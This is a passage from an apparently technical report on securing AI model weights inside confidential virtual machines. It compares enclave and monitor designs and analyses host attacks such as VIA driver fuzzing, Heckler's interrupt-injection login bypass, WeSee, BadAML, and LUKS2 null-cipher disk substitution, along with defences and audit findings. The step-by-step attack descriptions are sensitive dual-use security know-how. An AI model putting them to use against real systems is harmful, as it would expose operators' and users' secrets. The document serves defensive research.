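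1. The attacker adds the enclave's memory to the kernel's page tables and tries to read it. The processor finds that VMPL1 has no permission and raises a fault.
2. The attacker runs RMPADJUST to get permission. This fails because a level can't raise its own permissions.
3. The attacker interrupts the enclave to read its registers. The monitor has already saved them in memory that the kernel can't access.
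4. The attacker loads an altered enclave that will reveal the key. The monitor measures it, and the key server rejects the unfamiliar measurement.
5. The attacker asks the Secure Processor for the key that protects the enclave's stored data. The Secure Processor mixes the requester's level into this key, so the kernel gets a different one.

The kernel also can't use page faults to spy on the enclave, as it could with SGX, because the monitor controls the enclave's page tables. An attacker who also controls the host can still do this through the nested page tables. Wang and colleagues exclude side channels from their threat model, along with several published attacks on SEV-SNP.

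The attacker still controls when the enclave runs, and can delay it or never start it. The enclave also relies on the kernel for files and network connections, so the attacker can drop some messages and deliver others, or cut the enclave off completely. For instance, if the enclave needs to check whether the key server has withdrawn approval of a measurement, the attacker can block the answer. The enclave should then stop, since continuing could be unsafe.

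False inputs are more dangerous because they can make the enclave's own code compromise it. The kernel can mount the same Iago attacks as on SGX, such as returning an old file, and NestedSGX leaves the defence to the enclave's developer. NestedSGX can run Occlum, which handles some of these attacks but has had bugs. The attacker can also make valid requests, and doesn't need the key if the enclave will decrypt the weights for any program that requests it.

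The kernel can still read everything outside the enclave, including any decrypted weights and prompts that ordinary programs handle. In the earlier risk model, suppose the whole inference server runs in the enclave, and an attacker who has taken over the kernel or the management agent has a 10% chance, again an invented figure, of breaking into it. The risk from the kernel and the agent falls from about 3% to 0.3%. The inference server's own 5% doesn't change, so the total falls from 7.8% to about 5.3%. If the enclave holds only the key and ordinary programs use the decrypted weights, the total stays at 7.8%.

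Wang and colleagues didn't test a language model. They reserved 512 MB for the monitor and all the enclaves, far too little for even the smallest Llama 2 model. A larger reservation may be possible, but most large models would also need a GPU.

### Restricting programs instead

Cabin treats the guest kernel as trusted and tries to keep attackers from reaching it. In the example machine, the inference server would run at a lower level. If a remote user took over the server, its system calls would go first to the proxy kernel, which can block them, handle some itself and forward the others. Cabin can also make a program's code executable but unreadable, which makes it harder for an attacker to find existing code to reuse.

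Cabin adds about 18,000 lines of code, more than twice as many as NestedSGX, and 11,000 of them are in the proxy kernel. Mei and colleagues report an average slowdown of about 5% on one set of computing tests. For a set of cryptographic tests, they imply a 5% slowdown in their summary but give 10% in their introduction. Page faults took about 2.3 times as long, and many system calls were several times slower.

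Cabin hides nothing from a compromised kernel, and it doesn't address side channels. An attacker can still exploit a kernel flaw through any system call that the proxy kernel forwards. The prototype also supports only single-threaded programs, which rules out most inference servers.

PS-UIE addresses a different problem, which is that a CVM's launch measurement doesn't cover programs loaded later. Linux can enforce a list of approved programs itself, as RAND's rule would require, but then the guest kernel judges what is safe. PS-UIE moves the decision to COCONUT-SVSM:

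1. A program asks the guest kernel to run a file or load a shared library.
2. Before making the file's contents executable, the kernel sends the details to the monitor at VMPL0.
3. The monitor hashes the executable parts and compares them with a signed list.
4. It tells the kernel to allow or refuse the request, and records the event in a log.
5. The virtual TPM keeps a running hash of the log. A remote party can request a signed copy of this hash and use it to detect missing or altered entries.

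Mao and Chang added about 2,500 lines of code to the monitor, 4,100 to the guest kernel and 1,450 for tools that prepare the list and check the log. With the list enforced, a 4-kilobyte program took 11% longer to start, and a 1-megabyte program took about nine times as long. Loading 16 libraries took about two and a half times as long. The delay would matter little for a server that loads its software once and runs for weeks. Mao and Chang also built a shortcut with better results, but it speeds up only the rejection of files that are definitely not on the list.

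Step 2 is the weak point because Mao and Chang assume that the kernel reports every file, and a compromised kernel could skip the report. PS-UIE can therefore stop an operator from starting an unapproved program, but not an attacker who controls the kernel. The kernel can also still read all the guest's memory. Protecting the kernel's code, as Veil does, would make the reporting harder to disable.

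An approved list also has limits on an AI server. PS-UIE would check the Python interpreter but not the scripts it runs. It also blocks code that a program generates in memory, which some machine-learning libraries use for speed.

### Controlling or inspecting the guest from outside

Two other designs put the trusted component outside the CVM. *duet*, by Akkus and Rimac, protects users from the people who run a service. A small controller in an SGX enclave creates the CVM and holds the only key for logging in to it. The service's owner sends commands to the controller, which runs them and records each command and its output. Users check the controller's attestation and read the log before sending any data.

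Before the owner can change a CVM that has already served users, the controller must switch it to update mode and stop the long-running programs that the owner started. This makes it harder to copy users' data out of a running program. The controller is about 1,000 lines of Python, but users must also trust Gramine and the Python interpreter. Akkus and Rimac tested whether the system worked but reported no performance figures.

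The log is useful only if users can judge whether the installation commands it lists are harmless, and the design assumes that the service's code is public. Duet also does not protect against a compromised guest kernel, which can read the users' data and send false output to the controller.

*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for kernel break-ins on Arm's version of CVMs. Its inspection code runs in the Realm Management Monitor, trusted software that manages all the confidential guests on an Arm server. The code reads a guest's memory and registers directly, so an intruder in the guest can't interfere with it. In tests, RealmEye detected real malware that hides programs and redirects system calls.

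A hostile host could warn an intruder of an inspection, so RealmEye can choose its own inspection times and hide them from the host. But it only detects break-ins, so an intruder might copy the weights before the next inspection.

Qu and colleagues argue that their design requires no new trust, because the guest already relies on the Realm Management Monitor. But the design adds code that can read any confidential guest on the server and export what it finds. On AMD, the earlier system 00SEVen does similar inspections from VMPL0. Qu and colleagues write that Arm has no equivalent privilege levels inside a guest, which is inconsistent with Wang and colleagues' description of planes.

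### What is in use

Asad and colleagues write that most SEV-SNP deployments beyond the simplest have a secure VM service module (SVSM). But the guest kernel may still be able to read the weights when an SVSM is running. AMD designed its SVSM for jobs such as hosting a virtual TPM, and Ahmad and colleagues note that the guest kernel is trusted in its threat model.

The module's author also matters. Akkus and Rimac found that Azure placed its own closed-source firmware between the guest and AMD's hardware. The guest could get its attestation report only through a virtual TPM, so customers had to trust Microsoft's code. If a provider's closed-source module runs at VMPL0, customers must trust the provider, which confidential VMs were meant to avoid.

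Veil, NestedSGX, Cabin, PS-UIE, duet and RealmEye are research prototypes. The first five ran on real servers, but Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye on Arm's software simulator, so its speed on real hardware is unknown.

### Five questions that divide the positions

The choice between a whole virtual machine, a small enclave, a reduced guest and a distrusted guest kernel depends on five factual questions:

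1. **How much of the guest kernel can a hostile host reach?** If hardening leaves only a little code exposed, a full kernel adds less risk than its size suggests. If much remains exposed, there is a stronger case for removing the kernel or hiding the secrets from it.
2. **How much risk do the other services in the guest add?** If attackers mostly get in through management agents and container software, removing those may help more than replacing the kernel.
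3. **Do AI accelerators require the whole virtual machine?** If the GPU driver needs Linux and handles decrypted weights, an enclave can protect the key but not the weights in use.
4. **Can outsiders check what runs inside?** A large guest is easier to accept if users can identify all its code and someone has examined it. A small program has less of an advantage if its source code is secret.
5. **Do hardware flaws matter more than the amount of software?** Each design relies on the processor to enforce its boundary. If attackers can break that protection more easily than they can find software flaws, a smaller TCB gives little extra security.

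## How much of the guest kernel a hostile host can reach

A hostile host can reach a small part of a Linux kernel hardened for confidential computing, and a much larger part of an ordinary one. Intel's engineers found more than 26,000 places where a desktop Linux kernel reads values that a host could control. Filters and settings cut the number to about 1,500, but a single flaw in one of those can be enough to take over the guest. Counting risky code also doesn't account for some of the best-known recent attacks, which misused parts of the kernel that were working as designed.

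### When the hardware is hostile

A network driver reads the length of each incoming message from the network card. Linux developers have long assumed that this length is correct, because a card that reported wrong lengths was broken and would be replaced. In a CVM, the card is usually emulated by a program on the host, so a hostile host can report any length. If the driver copies that many bytes without checking, it may overwrite its own memory. Reshetova, Kuppuswamy and Shishkin (2022), in *Hardening Linux guest kernel for CC*, warn that one such bug can let the host read or write the guest kernel's memory.

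The host is also a stronger attacker than a tampered device plugged into a physical machine. Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues (2021) point out in *VIA* that the host can pause the guest at any moment and watch for signs of what it is doing. The host can also detach and reattach a virtual device, so it may be able to retry a failed attack.

On TDX, a typical read from a device works like this:

1. The guest kernel runs an instruction that reads a device register.
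2. The TDX module can't supply the value, so it raises an exception inside the guest.
3. The guest's exception handler works out what the instruction was trying to read and sends a request to the host.
4. The host returns a value, and the driver carries on as if it had come from real hardware.

Intel considers the handler simple enough not to need a deep security review. The danger is in the code that later uses the value, and that code is spread across the kernel.

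| Input | What the host can do | Main defence in Intel's hardened kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Device registers | Return any value when a driver reads one | Run only approved drivers, and block most input/output ports |
| PCI configuration (the data that identifies a device and the memory it needs) | Invent devices, or request memory areas that overlap | Block reads for unapproved devices, and check for overlaps |
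| Model-specific registers (processor settings) | Supply the values of some of them | Rely on the TDX module for the rest, and switch off complex features |
| Processor feature list | Claim features that lead the kernel into untested code | Accept host answers only in a range reserved for hypervisors |
| Shared memory | Change messages, lengths and positions at any time | Keep the driver's own records in private memory |
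| Interrupts | Send them at chosen moments, or withhold them | Block the numbers that the processor uses for its own errors |
| Firmware tables | Describe false hardware, or include harmful code | Measure the tables and ignore most of them |

Model-specific registers are among the safer inputs. The kernel mostly reads single bits from them, so a false value rarely leads to a bad memory access. Shared memory is harder to handle because the host can change a value after the guest has checked it.

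Linux normally gathers randomness from the timing of interrupts, which the host controls, so a host might be able to predict the guest's encryption keys. A TDX guest therefore won't boot unless it can mix in 256 bits from the processor's random number generator. The host could also supply a false time through KVM's clock, so Intel tells users to turn that clock off and rely on a processor counter that the TDX module protects. The counter always moves forward but doesn't give the date, so the guest needs a trusted time server for that.

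The guest's response to an attack depends partly on the host. When a hardened kernel detects something suspicious, the safest response is to stop. But the kernel has to stop its other virtual processors by sending them interrupts, which the host can block. Intel lists a fully reliable emergency stop as future work.

### Intel's search for risky code

Intel's engineers had to find every place where the kernel uses a value from the host. Reshetova, Lengyel and colleagues' *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Guest Linux Kernel Hardening Strategy* describes their method, which combines automatic analysis, human review and fuzzing (running a program many times on altered input to see what breaks).

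1. They listed the basic functions that read from the host, such as the one that reads a device register.
2. An open-source code checker called Smatch marked every value from these functions as tainted and followed it through the kernel. If a driver reads a number, subtracts one and passes the result to another function, the result is tainted too.
3. A script removed findings in code that the hardened kernel switches off.
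4. Engineers read the remaining locations one by one. They looked for host values used as addresses, array positions or loop limits, and for values that could weaken security in other ways, such as by changing the clock.
5. A fuzzer fed altered values to a running guest. The engineers then compared the code it had reached with the list from Smatch.

The last step checked the earlier ones. If the fuzzer reached code that was supposed to be off, a filter had failed. If it reached a host input that wasn't on the list, Smatch had missed that input. Smatch could miss inputs because it only recognizes reads that go through a known function, and drivers often read shared memory directly.

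Reshetova, Kuppuswamy and Shishkin report 26,371 input locations in version 5.11 of the kernel with a desktop configuration, 90% of them in drivers. A CVM needs very few drivers, so the obvious first step was to block the rest with a filter. But Linux runs a driver's initialization function before the filter can act, and some of these functions read from the hardware. In version 5.15, they found 198 such functions with 5,198 input locations. Of these locations, 772 read PCI configuration, 91 read processor registers, and the remaining 4,300 or so read device registers and ports. The published data appear to come from a kernel built with every option enabled, so a normal kernel would contain fewer input locations.

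After the filters for these early reads and other cuts, Reshetova, Lengyel and colleagues still expected "well beyond 1500" locations. The 2022 audit of version 5.15 gives a similar figure:

| Engineers' verdict | Locations | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 2,505 | The guest can't reach this code |
| Wrapper | 198 | The function passes the value on, so its callers need checking |
| Trusted | 76 | The value comes from the processor or the TDX module |
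| Safe | 1,126 | The code appears to handle the value properly |
| Concern | 81 | The code uses the value unsafely |

Without the excluded code, 1,481 locations remain, about 6% of the 26,371 in the desktop kernel. The comparison is rough because the two kernels differ in version and configuration. Of the 1,207 locations that the engineers judged safe or unsafe, about one in 15 was a concern. That is a high rate for mature code, though not every concern was exploitable.

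Fuzzing produced 28 repeatable failures, including eight out-of-bounds memory accesses and one use of memory the kernel had already freed. It reached 92% of the locations marked as a concern and 86% of those marked safe, so about 160 of the locations marked safe were assessed only by human judgement.

Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. Intel published the list of findings for a later kernel, version 6.0, but didn't say which ones its engineers considered safe. The team says that the method guarantees nothing, and that years of use without serious problems would be better evidence.

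### The filters and mainline Linux

Intel's hardened kernel has several filters. The driver filter allows only a handful of virtio drivers, which handle standard virtual devices such as network cards and disks. The port filter restricts port I/O, an older way of communicating with devices, to a few uses such as the clock and power management. It also catches drivers that start reading from ports before the driver filter can stop them. A third filter applies to ACPI, the standard through which firmware describes hardware to the operating system, and accepts only six of the more than 55 types of ACPI table.

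Device memory also stays private unless an approved driver needs to share it. If an unapproved driver tries to read its device, it reads the guest's own memory instead, and the host cannot control the result.

A kernel command-line setting can switch the filters off. The firmware measures the command line, so a key server can refuse to send secrets to a guest that uses this setting, but only if someone has configured the server to check for it.

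The filters were hard to get into mainline Linux, the official version from which other versions derive. In September 2022 the driver filter was still in Intel's own copy of the kernel. Reshetova, Kuppuswamy and Shishkin list three requests from the maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman. He wanted the filter to be in the kernel's general driver code and to cover devices plugged in through USB and Thunderbolt, and he wanted software outside the kernel to manage the list of approved devices. Intel had patches for the first two requests but not the third.

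Smaller defences have had more success. Mainline Linux now includes the random-number requirement, the limit on what the host can claim about processor features, and several fixes for hostile interrupts. The table filter seems to have been less successful, since recent attacks have used a type of table that it would have ignored.

A buyer therefore can't assume that "Linux on TDX" means Intel's hardened kernel. In the comparison by Kuvaiskii and colleagues, the Ubuntu kernel had about 14 times as many host inputs as the kernel patched for TDX. An AI company that builds its own guest image can get some of the same benefit by leaving out unneeded drivers. Intel's team rejected this as a general solution because Linux distributors want one kernel for all their customers, but that objection doesn't apply to a server that does only one job.

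The example machine also needs a GPU driver, which isn't on Intel's list. Users can approve extra devices through the command line, but Intel says this option is for debugging and warns against using it in production. The proper route is to audit and fuzz the driver before approving it, which is a lot of work for a GPU driver.

### Faults in 20 of 22 drivers

Hetzelt and colleagues built a fuzzer, also called VIA, to test how drivers handle hostile devices. Earlier tools ran a complete virtual machine for each test, which was slow. VIA runs the Linux kernel as a library inside an ordinary program and replaces the device with a simple simulation that returns altered data. It also skips the pauses drivers make while waiting for real hardware. VIA averaged 570 tests a second, about 2,700 times as many as the best earlier tool.

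Researchers used VIA to test 22 drivers in Linux 5.10 between November 2020 and February 2021. Nineteen were for common virtual devices and three for devices in Google's confidential virtual machines. VIA found 50 bugs, with at least one problem in 20 of the drivers. The researchers rated 27 bugs as severe, meaning they could leak or corrupt the guest's memory. Most of the others could only crash or hang the guest, which the host can do anyway.

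Many of the bugs came from the old assumption that devices behave correctly. One network driver kept the address of a private kernel object in memory that it shared with the device. A host could replace the address with one it chose, and the kernel would then treat the host's data as its own. Another bug, which affected every virtio driver, was in code that copies incoming data from shared to private memory. The code used the length that the device reported without checking it.

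The researchers turned three bugs into working attacks on a guest protected by SEV-ES, the version before SEV-SNP. They disabled the kernel's address randomization for these tests, although some of the same bugs leak the addresses an attacker would need to bypass it. SEV-SNP and TDX don't prevent this kind of attack, because the guest's own kernel makes the harmful change to its memory.

Intel's driver filter would have blocked 35 of these 50 bugs, including 21 of the 27 severe ones. The other 15 were in the shared virtio code and the three drivers on Intel's list that VIA tested. But a guest needs some kind of network connection, and the most severe virtio bugs were in the shared code.

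When Hetzelt and colleagues published VIA in 2021, developers had fixed or were fixing nine bugs, including the unchecked length. Intel's team has since audited and fuzzed the virtio code. The driver now keeps its list of free message slots in private memory, where the host can't alter it. But Intel has hardened only one of several virtio modes, and a program with enough privileges inside the guest can switch some of the others back on. The same kind of mistake keeps appearing. Liu and colleagues found the unchecked length in the network driver of Confidential Containers five years after VIA.

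### Hostile interrupts

An interrupt makes the processor stop what it is doing and run a handler in the kernel. Guests need interrupts for timers and devices, so the host must be able to send some. *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that a host could take over a guest by choosing which interrupt to send and when.

The main attack used interrupt 128. Old 32-bit programs raise this interrupt to make a system call, and the kernel puts the result in one of the program's registers. If the host sends the interrupt instead, the kernel performs a system call that the running program never requested and overwrites the same register, which might hold the result of a password check. OpenSSH, the standard remote login program, treats zero as a failed check and anything else as success, so changing the value let the researchers log in with a wrong password. They used the same method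 on sudo, which gives users administrator rights.

On SEV-SNP, the OpenSSH attack had an average success rate of about 45% with one interrupt. On TDX it always worked, but the researchers had added a waiting loop to the login program so that they didn't have to time the interrupt. The TDX result therefore shows that the interrupt gets through, but not that an attacker could time it correctly against an unmodified program.

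TDX blocks nearly all of the first 31 interrupts, which the processor uses to report its own errors, but the SEV-SNP guest received every interrupt, and 11 besides number 128 reached programs as error signals. The researchers used a false arithmetic error to change the results of a small neural network during training, succeeding about 42% of the time. They had first added an error handler to the network's code, and programs without one may crash instead.

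A stripped AI server has no remote login, which removes the most damaging target in the study. But other programs also keep important yes-or-no answers in registers, including programs that check signatures and attestation reports.

WeSee, a related attack from 2024, targets an exception that exists only on AMD's confidential machines. The processor normally raises it when the guest needs the hypervisor to handle an operation, and the handler then copies values between the guest's registers and a shared page. If the host triggers the exception falsely, the handler may copy out private data or copy in data that the guest never requested. WeSee used this to read and change the guest kernel's memory. Linux developers then changed the handler to check that the interrupted instruction needed the hypervisor.

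Fixing interrupt 128 was fairly easy. On TDX, Linux now checks whether the interrupt came from outside and stops the guest if it did. On SEV, Linux turns off support for 32-bit programs by default. The false error signals are much harder to handle in software. To tell whether an arithmetic error is real, the kernel might have to repeat the calculation. Schlüter and colleagues wrote that AMD systems had no fix for these signals in March 2024 and recommended filtering in hardware.

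AMD's newer processors have such a filter, called Secure AVIC, which lets the guest specify which interrupts the host may send. Guest support entered Linux with version 6.18, according to the *History log of /linux/arch/x86/kernel/apic/x2apic_savic.c*. Another AMD feature, Alternate Injection, moves the filtering to the secure VM service module, a small program that runs at the guest's most privileged level. Melody Wang posted the guest's side for review on July 29 (*Alternate Injection*, 2026). The host's side was also incomplete in June, when Wang was still adding part of the underlying mechanism (*KVM*, 2026).

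A guest on an older AMD server, or with a kernel older than 6.18, can't use Secure AVIC. Even with the fixes for interrupt 128 and WeSee, it may still be vulnerable to false error signals.

### BadAML and the measurement dispute

Some ACPI tables contain small programs as well as data. The kernel runs these programs, which are in ACPI Machine Language (AML), to set up devices. On a physical computer the programs come from the manufacturer, which the owner already trusts, but in a CVM they usually come from the host.

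*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) showed that a host can use AML to run code of its choice inside a guest. An AML program can have the kernel read or write almost any memory address, and the processor allows the access because it comes from inside the guest. The attack needs no bug in the AML interpreter, and it worked on both Linux and Windows.

The original BadAML researchers didn't control the cloud providers' hosts, so they loaded the harmful table from inside the guest. *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, 2026) describes a test from a real host. Meyer works on Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that runs each Kubernetes pod in its own CVM. His team passed a harmful table from the host to a guest and changed a test file in the guest's private memory. The test was easier than a real attack because the team had designed the file to be easy to find, but it confirmed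 that a host can use such a table to change a guest's private memory.

Takekoshi and colleagues say that BadAML works without affecting attestation. Intel says that the tables are measured and that a remote party can check them. The two claims seem to conflict, but they concern different measurements:

1. The processor or TDX module measures the guest's initial memory, which contains the firmware.
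2. The firmware starts and requests the ACPI tables from the host.
3. The firmware passes the tables to the kernel.
4. The kernel runs the AML programs in them.

The tables arrive in step 2, after the launch measurement in step 1, so a harmful table doesn't change that measurement on either platform. But on TDX, the standard firmware also records a hash of the tables in one of the extra measurement registers, which SEV-SNP lacks. According to Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution*, a copy of the official security advisory, Contrast was vulnerable on SEV-SNP but not on TDX because the TDX measurements covered the tables.

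The researchers are therefore right about an ordinary SEV-SNP guest, and Intel is right about TDX with suitable firmware. But a measurement on TDX helps only if the remote party compares it with a known good value. Takekoshi and colleagues ask who would audit tables that come from an untrusted cloud, and how. Intel concedes much of this point, warning that whoever checks the measurement may not realize what a given AML program can do to the kernel.

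Meyer's team decided against measuring the tables because Contrast would have needed a long list of approved values. The tables change with the guest's memory, processors and devices. An AI company with hundreds of identical servers would need a much shorter list, and could reasonably read and approve one or two sets of tables.

The alternative is a sandbox in which the kernel checks each memory access by an AML program and blocks it if the page is private. Legitimate AML programs need only device memory, which the guest shares with the host anyway. Takekoshi and colleagues tested the sandbox on 18 combinations of cloud provider, processor and operating system, and it stopped the attack in every case without breaking normal functions. Each memory access by AML took about 15% longer on Linux and 76% longer on Windows, but these accesses are few and most happen at startup.

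Contrast has included a version of the sandbox since release 1.18.0. GitLab's *GHSA-g9ww-x58f-9g6m* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.4 out of 10 and notes that it affects confidential computing generally, not just Contrast. Foing's *ACPI* proposed a similar check for mainline Linux in 2026, but in late July Meyer was still describing Contrast's version as a patch to its own kernel. AMD advises customers to measure the tables or remove anything harmful from them. Meyer replies that COCONUT-SVSM, the main tool AMD suggests for measuring them, isn't ready for production and that cloud providers generally don't offer it.

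The sandbox stops BadAML completely, as the Contrast advisory says, but a hostile host could still use a malformed table to exploit a bug in the interpreter, which runs with the kernel's full privileges. Intel hasn't hardened the interpreter and describes doing so as considerable future work. Intel's table filter doesn't solve the problem, because one of the six table types it permits, the DSDT, can contain large AML programs.

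### The reachable part beside the whole

Linux has about 40 million lines of source code, and the guest kernels measured by Misono and colleagues and by Kuvaiskii and colleagues contain roughly 2 million. The Linux project publishes thousands of CVE entries a year, but the total is a poor measure of how many flaws an attacker could use, because developers assign CVE numbers to almost any fix that might affect security.

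A rough calculation puts these numbers in proportion. Let N be the number of entries in a year, c the share in code that the guest contains, and h the share of those in code that handles host input. The expected number of flaws within the host's reach is

N × c × h

Suppose N is 5,000, a round number chosen for illustration. If flaws are spread evenly over the source, c is 2 million divided by 40 million, or 5%, which gives 250 flaws a year in the guest's kernel. The value of h is unknown for Linux. In Gramine-TDX, the small replacement kernel, about 9% of the code needs hardening against the host. Linux does much more that has nothing to do with the host, so h might be as low as 1%. These two values of h give between about 3 and 22 flaws a year.

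Flaws aren't spread evenly. People test widely used code more, so they find more of its bugs, and c may be well above 5%. Many of the flaws would only crash the guest. Even so, the estimate suggests that a hostile host can use only a tiny fraction of the Linux flaws published each year, but that a new usable flaw turns up every few months, which is often enough to matter to someone protecting valuable weights.

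The calculation leaves out BadAML and Heckler because neither began as an ordinary coding error. Removing 32-bit support would still protect a kernel from the attack with interrupt 128, and removing the AML interpreter would protect it from BadAML. But few builders can remove ACPI, because a kernel without it may fail to recognize its processors and devices. The number of features that accept instructions from the host is a better guide to the risk from this attacker than the number of lines of code.

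### Whether AI bug-finding favours the attacker

AI models can now search large amounts of code for flaws, and anyone can read the Linux source. The small size of the kernel's host-facing part should help defenders, as should Intel's method, which already produces a list of places to check. Intel's engineers had to review those places by hand, and their conclusions apply to a new kernel version only where the code still matches. An AI model could repeat the review for every release. VIA also showed that people can test many drivers quickly without special hardware.

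The code that handles SEV-SNP and TDX themselves is harder to test. Google's automatic kernel tester, syzbot, uses an AI model to decide which patches are worth fuzzing. syzbot's *AI Trajectory* records one case in which the model rejected a patch to the host's SEV-SNP and TDX code because the test machines lacked the necessary processors. This is a single example from the host's side of Linux, but the guest's side has the same problem. A hostile cloud provider has plenty of these processors. Intel, AMD and the large cloud companies do too, so defenders can test this code if they choose to pay for the testing.

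Getting fixes into use has also been a bigger obstacle so far than finding bugs. VIA reported 50 bugs, and developers had dealt with nine before publication. Intel's driver filter was still not in mainline Linux after its engineers had shown that drivers were 90% of the problem. BadAML was published with a working defence, but nine months later Contrast still had to maintain its own patch. If AI produces many more reports, maintainers may fall further behind, while attackers can read each public fix and look for guests that don't have it yet.

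CVMs lengthen that delay because every kernel fix needs a new image and a newly approved measurement. AI bug-finding therefore probably helps attackers more when the target is a standard kernel that its owner updates every few months. An operator with a small image, few drivers and a way to replace the whole fleet within a day is in a much better position, because they can use AI to check the few remaining host inputs before each release.

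## What the services in the guest add

Besides the kernel, a CVM's guest runs services that unlock the disk, fetch keys, collect logs and start the application. Several of them usually run with full administrator rights, so a flaw in one can expose as much as a flaw in the kernel. These services mainly increase the risk from a hostile host or an operator. A remote user mainly reaches the inference server, which every design needs in some form.

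The table covers the example machine's software apart from the kernel and the GPU driver. It also includes remote login and logging, which ordinary Linux servers normally have.

| Component | Who can reach it | With what input | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot configuration | Host | Kernel command line, initial file system, hardware tables, settings files | Weights and prompts |
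| Disk encryption | Host | Altered disk headers and data | Whatever the guest stores, and everything else if it reads programs or settings from the disk |
| Remote login | Operator; host, through the network or a virtual serial port | Passwords, keys and commands | Weights and prompts |
| Management agent | Operator; host, if it relays commands or settings | Commands and settings | Weights and prompts |
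| Logging | Any program in the guest; remote user, through text that ends up in a log | Log messages | Mostly prompts, and sometimes keys |
| Container runtime | Host or operator, whichever delivers the package; an attacker inside a container | Container images, start commands, requests from the container | Weights and prompts |
| Key client | Host, which carries the traffic; key server | Network messages | Weights |
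| Inference server | Remote user; supplier of the model | Prompts, images, video, model files | Weights and prompts |

The entries for the agent and the container runtime assume that both run with administrator rights. An agent with few rights exposes much less, because an attacker who compromises it needs a second flaw to gain administrator rights.

A hostile host, an operator or a supplier can also sign up as a customer and send prompts. All four attackers can therefore reach the inference server, but a remote user can reach almost nothing else in the table directly.

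### Disk encryption that a host could switch off

LUKS2 is the usual format for encrypted disks on Linux, and cryptsetup is the standard program for opening them. At the end of October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* disclosed that a host could make eight confidential-computing systems use an unencrypted disk as if it were encrypted. The firm had found the problem three weeks earlier during a security review.

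A LUKS2 disk begins with a header that anyone holding the disk can read and change. A random volume key encrypts the data, and the header contains one or more keyslots, each with a copy of the volume key encrypted under a passphrase. The header also names the cipher for each keyslot and the cipher for the data, and stores a hash of the volume key so that cryptsetup can check the passphrase.

One of the ciphers that LUKS2 allows is a null cipher, which ignores its key and returns the data unchanged. This made a simple attack possible:

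1. The host writes a header that names the null cipher for both the keyslot and the data, and adjusts the stored hash to match.
2. The CVM starts, obtains its secret passphrase and asks cryptsetup to open the disk.
3. A keyslot with a null cipher opens with any passphrase, so cryptsetup reports success.
4. The CVM reads its settings from the disk and writes its secrets there in plain text.

The host can do this without any keys because it needs only write access to the disk, which a hostile host always has. One of the eight systems was Constellation, Edgeless Systems' version of Kubernetes for CVMs. Its software treated any disk that opened successfully as confidential, according to *CVE-2025-58356* (2025), an entry in a database run by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The entry rates the flaw's severity 8.3 out of 10.

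LUKS was designed to protect against someone who steals a laptop or a server's disk and tries to read it. Changing the header wouldn't help the thief, because the owner no longer has the disk and won't write new secrets to it. In a CVM, the host holds the disk while the guest is using it and can rewrite it at any time. The cryptsetup maintainers told Trail of Bits that LUKS isn't meant to guarantee integrity in that setting, and that they need null ciphers for backward compatibility. People sometimes use a null cipher to create an empty container that they will encrypt later.

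The maintainers had already guarded against a similar attack in cryptsetup 1.6.8, which began to accept only an empty passphrase when a disk used a null cipher. The rule was meant to stop an attacker from substituting a disk with a faked header, but it covered the older LUKS format and not LUKS2 keyslots.

Version 2.8.1 of cryptsetup partially fixes the problem by applying the same rule to LUKS2. A CVM's passphrase isn't empty, so the simple attack now fails. Trail of Bits dates this release to October 19, but SUSE's *Package Release Info* shows that the Linux distributor adopted it on August 21, seven weeks before Trail of Bits found the problem.

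The fix was only partial because cryptsetup 2.8.1 still accepts a null cipher for the data. An attacker can copy the header from a disk that the CVM formatted earlier and change only the data cipher to null. The CVM's passphrase still opens the unchanged keyslot, cryptsetup reports no error, and the guest again writes its secrets in plain text.

The guest therefore has to check the header itself, and it must first copy the header to a file in protected memory. If it checked the header on the disk, the host could supply a good header for the check and a bad one when cryptsetup opened the disk. Cryptsetup has an option to read the header from a separate file, so the guest can check its copy and then open the disk using that copy.

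Trail of Bits describes three ways to check it:

- The guest can compute a message authentication code, a kind of hash that requires a secret key, when it first creates the disk. Any later change to the header then produces a mismatch. Trail of Bits prefers this method, and Flashbots and Fortanix adopted it.
- The guest can check that each field has a safe value, for example that there is exactly one keyslot and that both ciphers are the expected ones. This works with existing disks, but the developer has to think of every dangerous setting. Edgeless Systems, Oasis, Dstack, Cosmian and Secret Network chose it.
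- The guest can add the header's settings to its attestation measurements, so that the key server decides whether to release the key.

The eighth system was Confidential Containers, whose developers said the affected code wasn't yet used in production. Trail of Bits had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw in any of the systems.

The first method is the safest because the null cipher isn't the only danger in the header. An attacker could use an earlier flaw, from 2021, in cryptsetup's automatic recovery process to decrypt a whole disk silently. But even a perfect header check doesn't protect the data from tampering. LUKS2's default encryption produces ciphertext of the same length as the original, which leaves no room for a code that would reveal a change, and the host can still replace a block with an older version.

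In the example machine, the damage would depend on what the guest stores on its disk. If the guest keeps a decrypted copy of the weights there to speed up the next start, the host gets them. Saved logs could expose prompts in the same way. Meta's guest and Signal's enclave both avoid the problem by keeping no persistent data, which suggests that removing persistent storage matters more here than the choice between a CVM and an enclave.

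### Findings from the WhatsApp audit

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), Trail of Bits' audit of Meta's WhatsApp service, shows in detail how a real AI guest can fail. The audit took 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025, with two spent on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. The team of six had the source code and access to running machines, and assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers.

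They reported 28 findings, of which they rated eight as high severity, four as medium, four as low and 12 as informational. The findings fall into five groups according to where the fault lay, though a few could fit more than one group:

| Where the fault lay | Findings | High severity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest configuration, guest software or unmeasured input | 9 | 3 | Telemetry settings from the host; no check that the GPU was genuine |
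| Checks on the processor's attestation | 4 | 3 | Clients accepted old reports, and reports from processors that Meta didn't own |
| Building and publishing the guest image | 5 | 2 | Outsiders couldn't rebuild the image; clients accepted entries from test logs |
| Users' connections and anonymity | 9 | 0 | Meta could give one user a special key and so recognise that user's requests |
| Leaks through the processor's cache | 1 | 0 | Memory access while splitting text into tokens |

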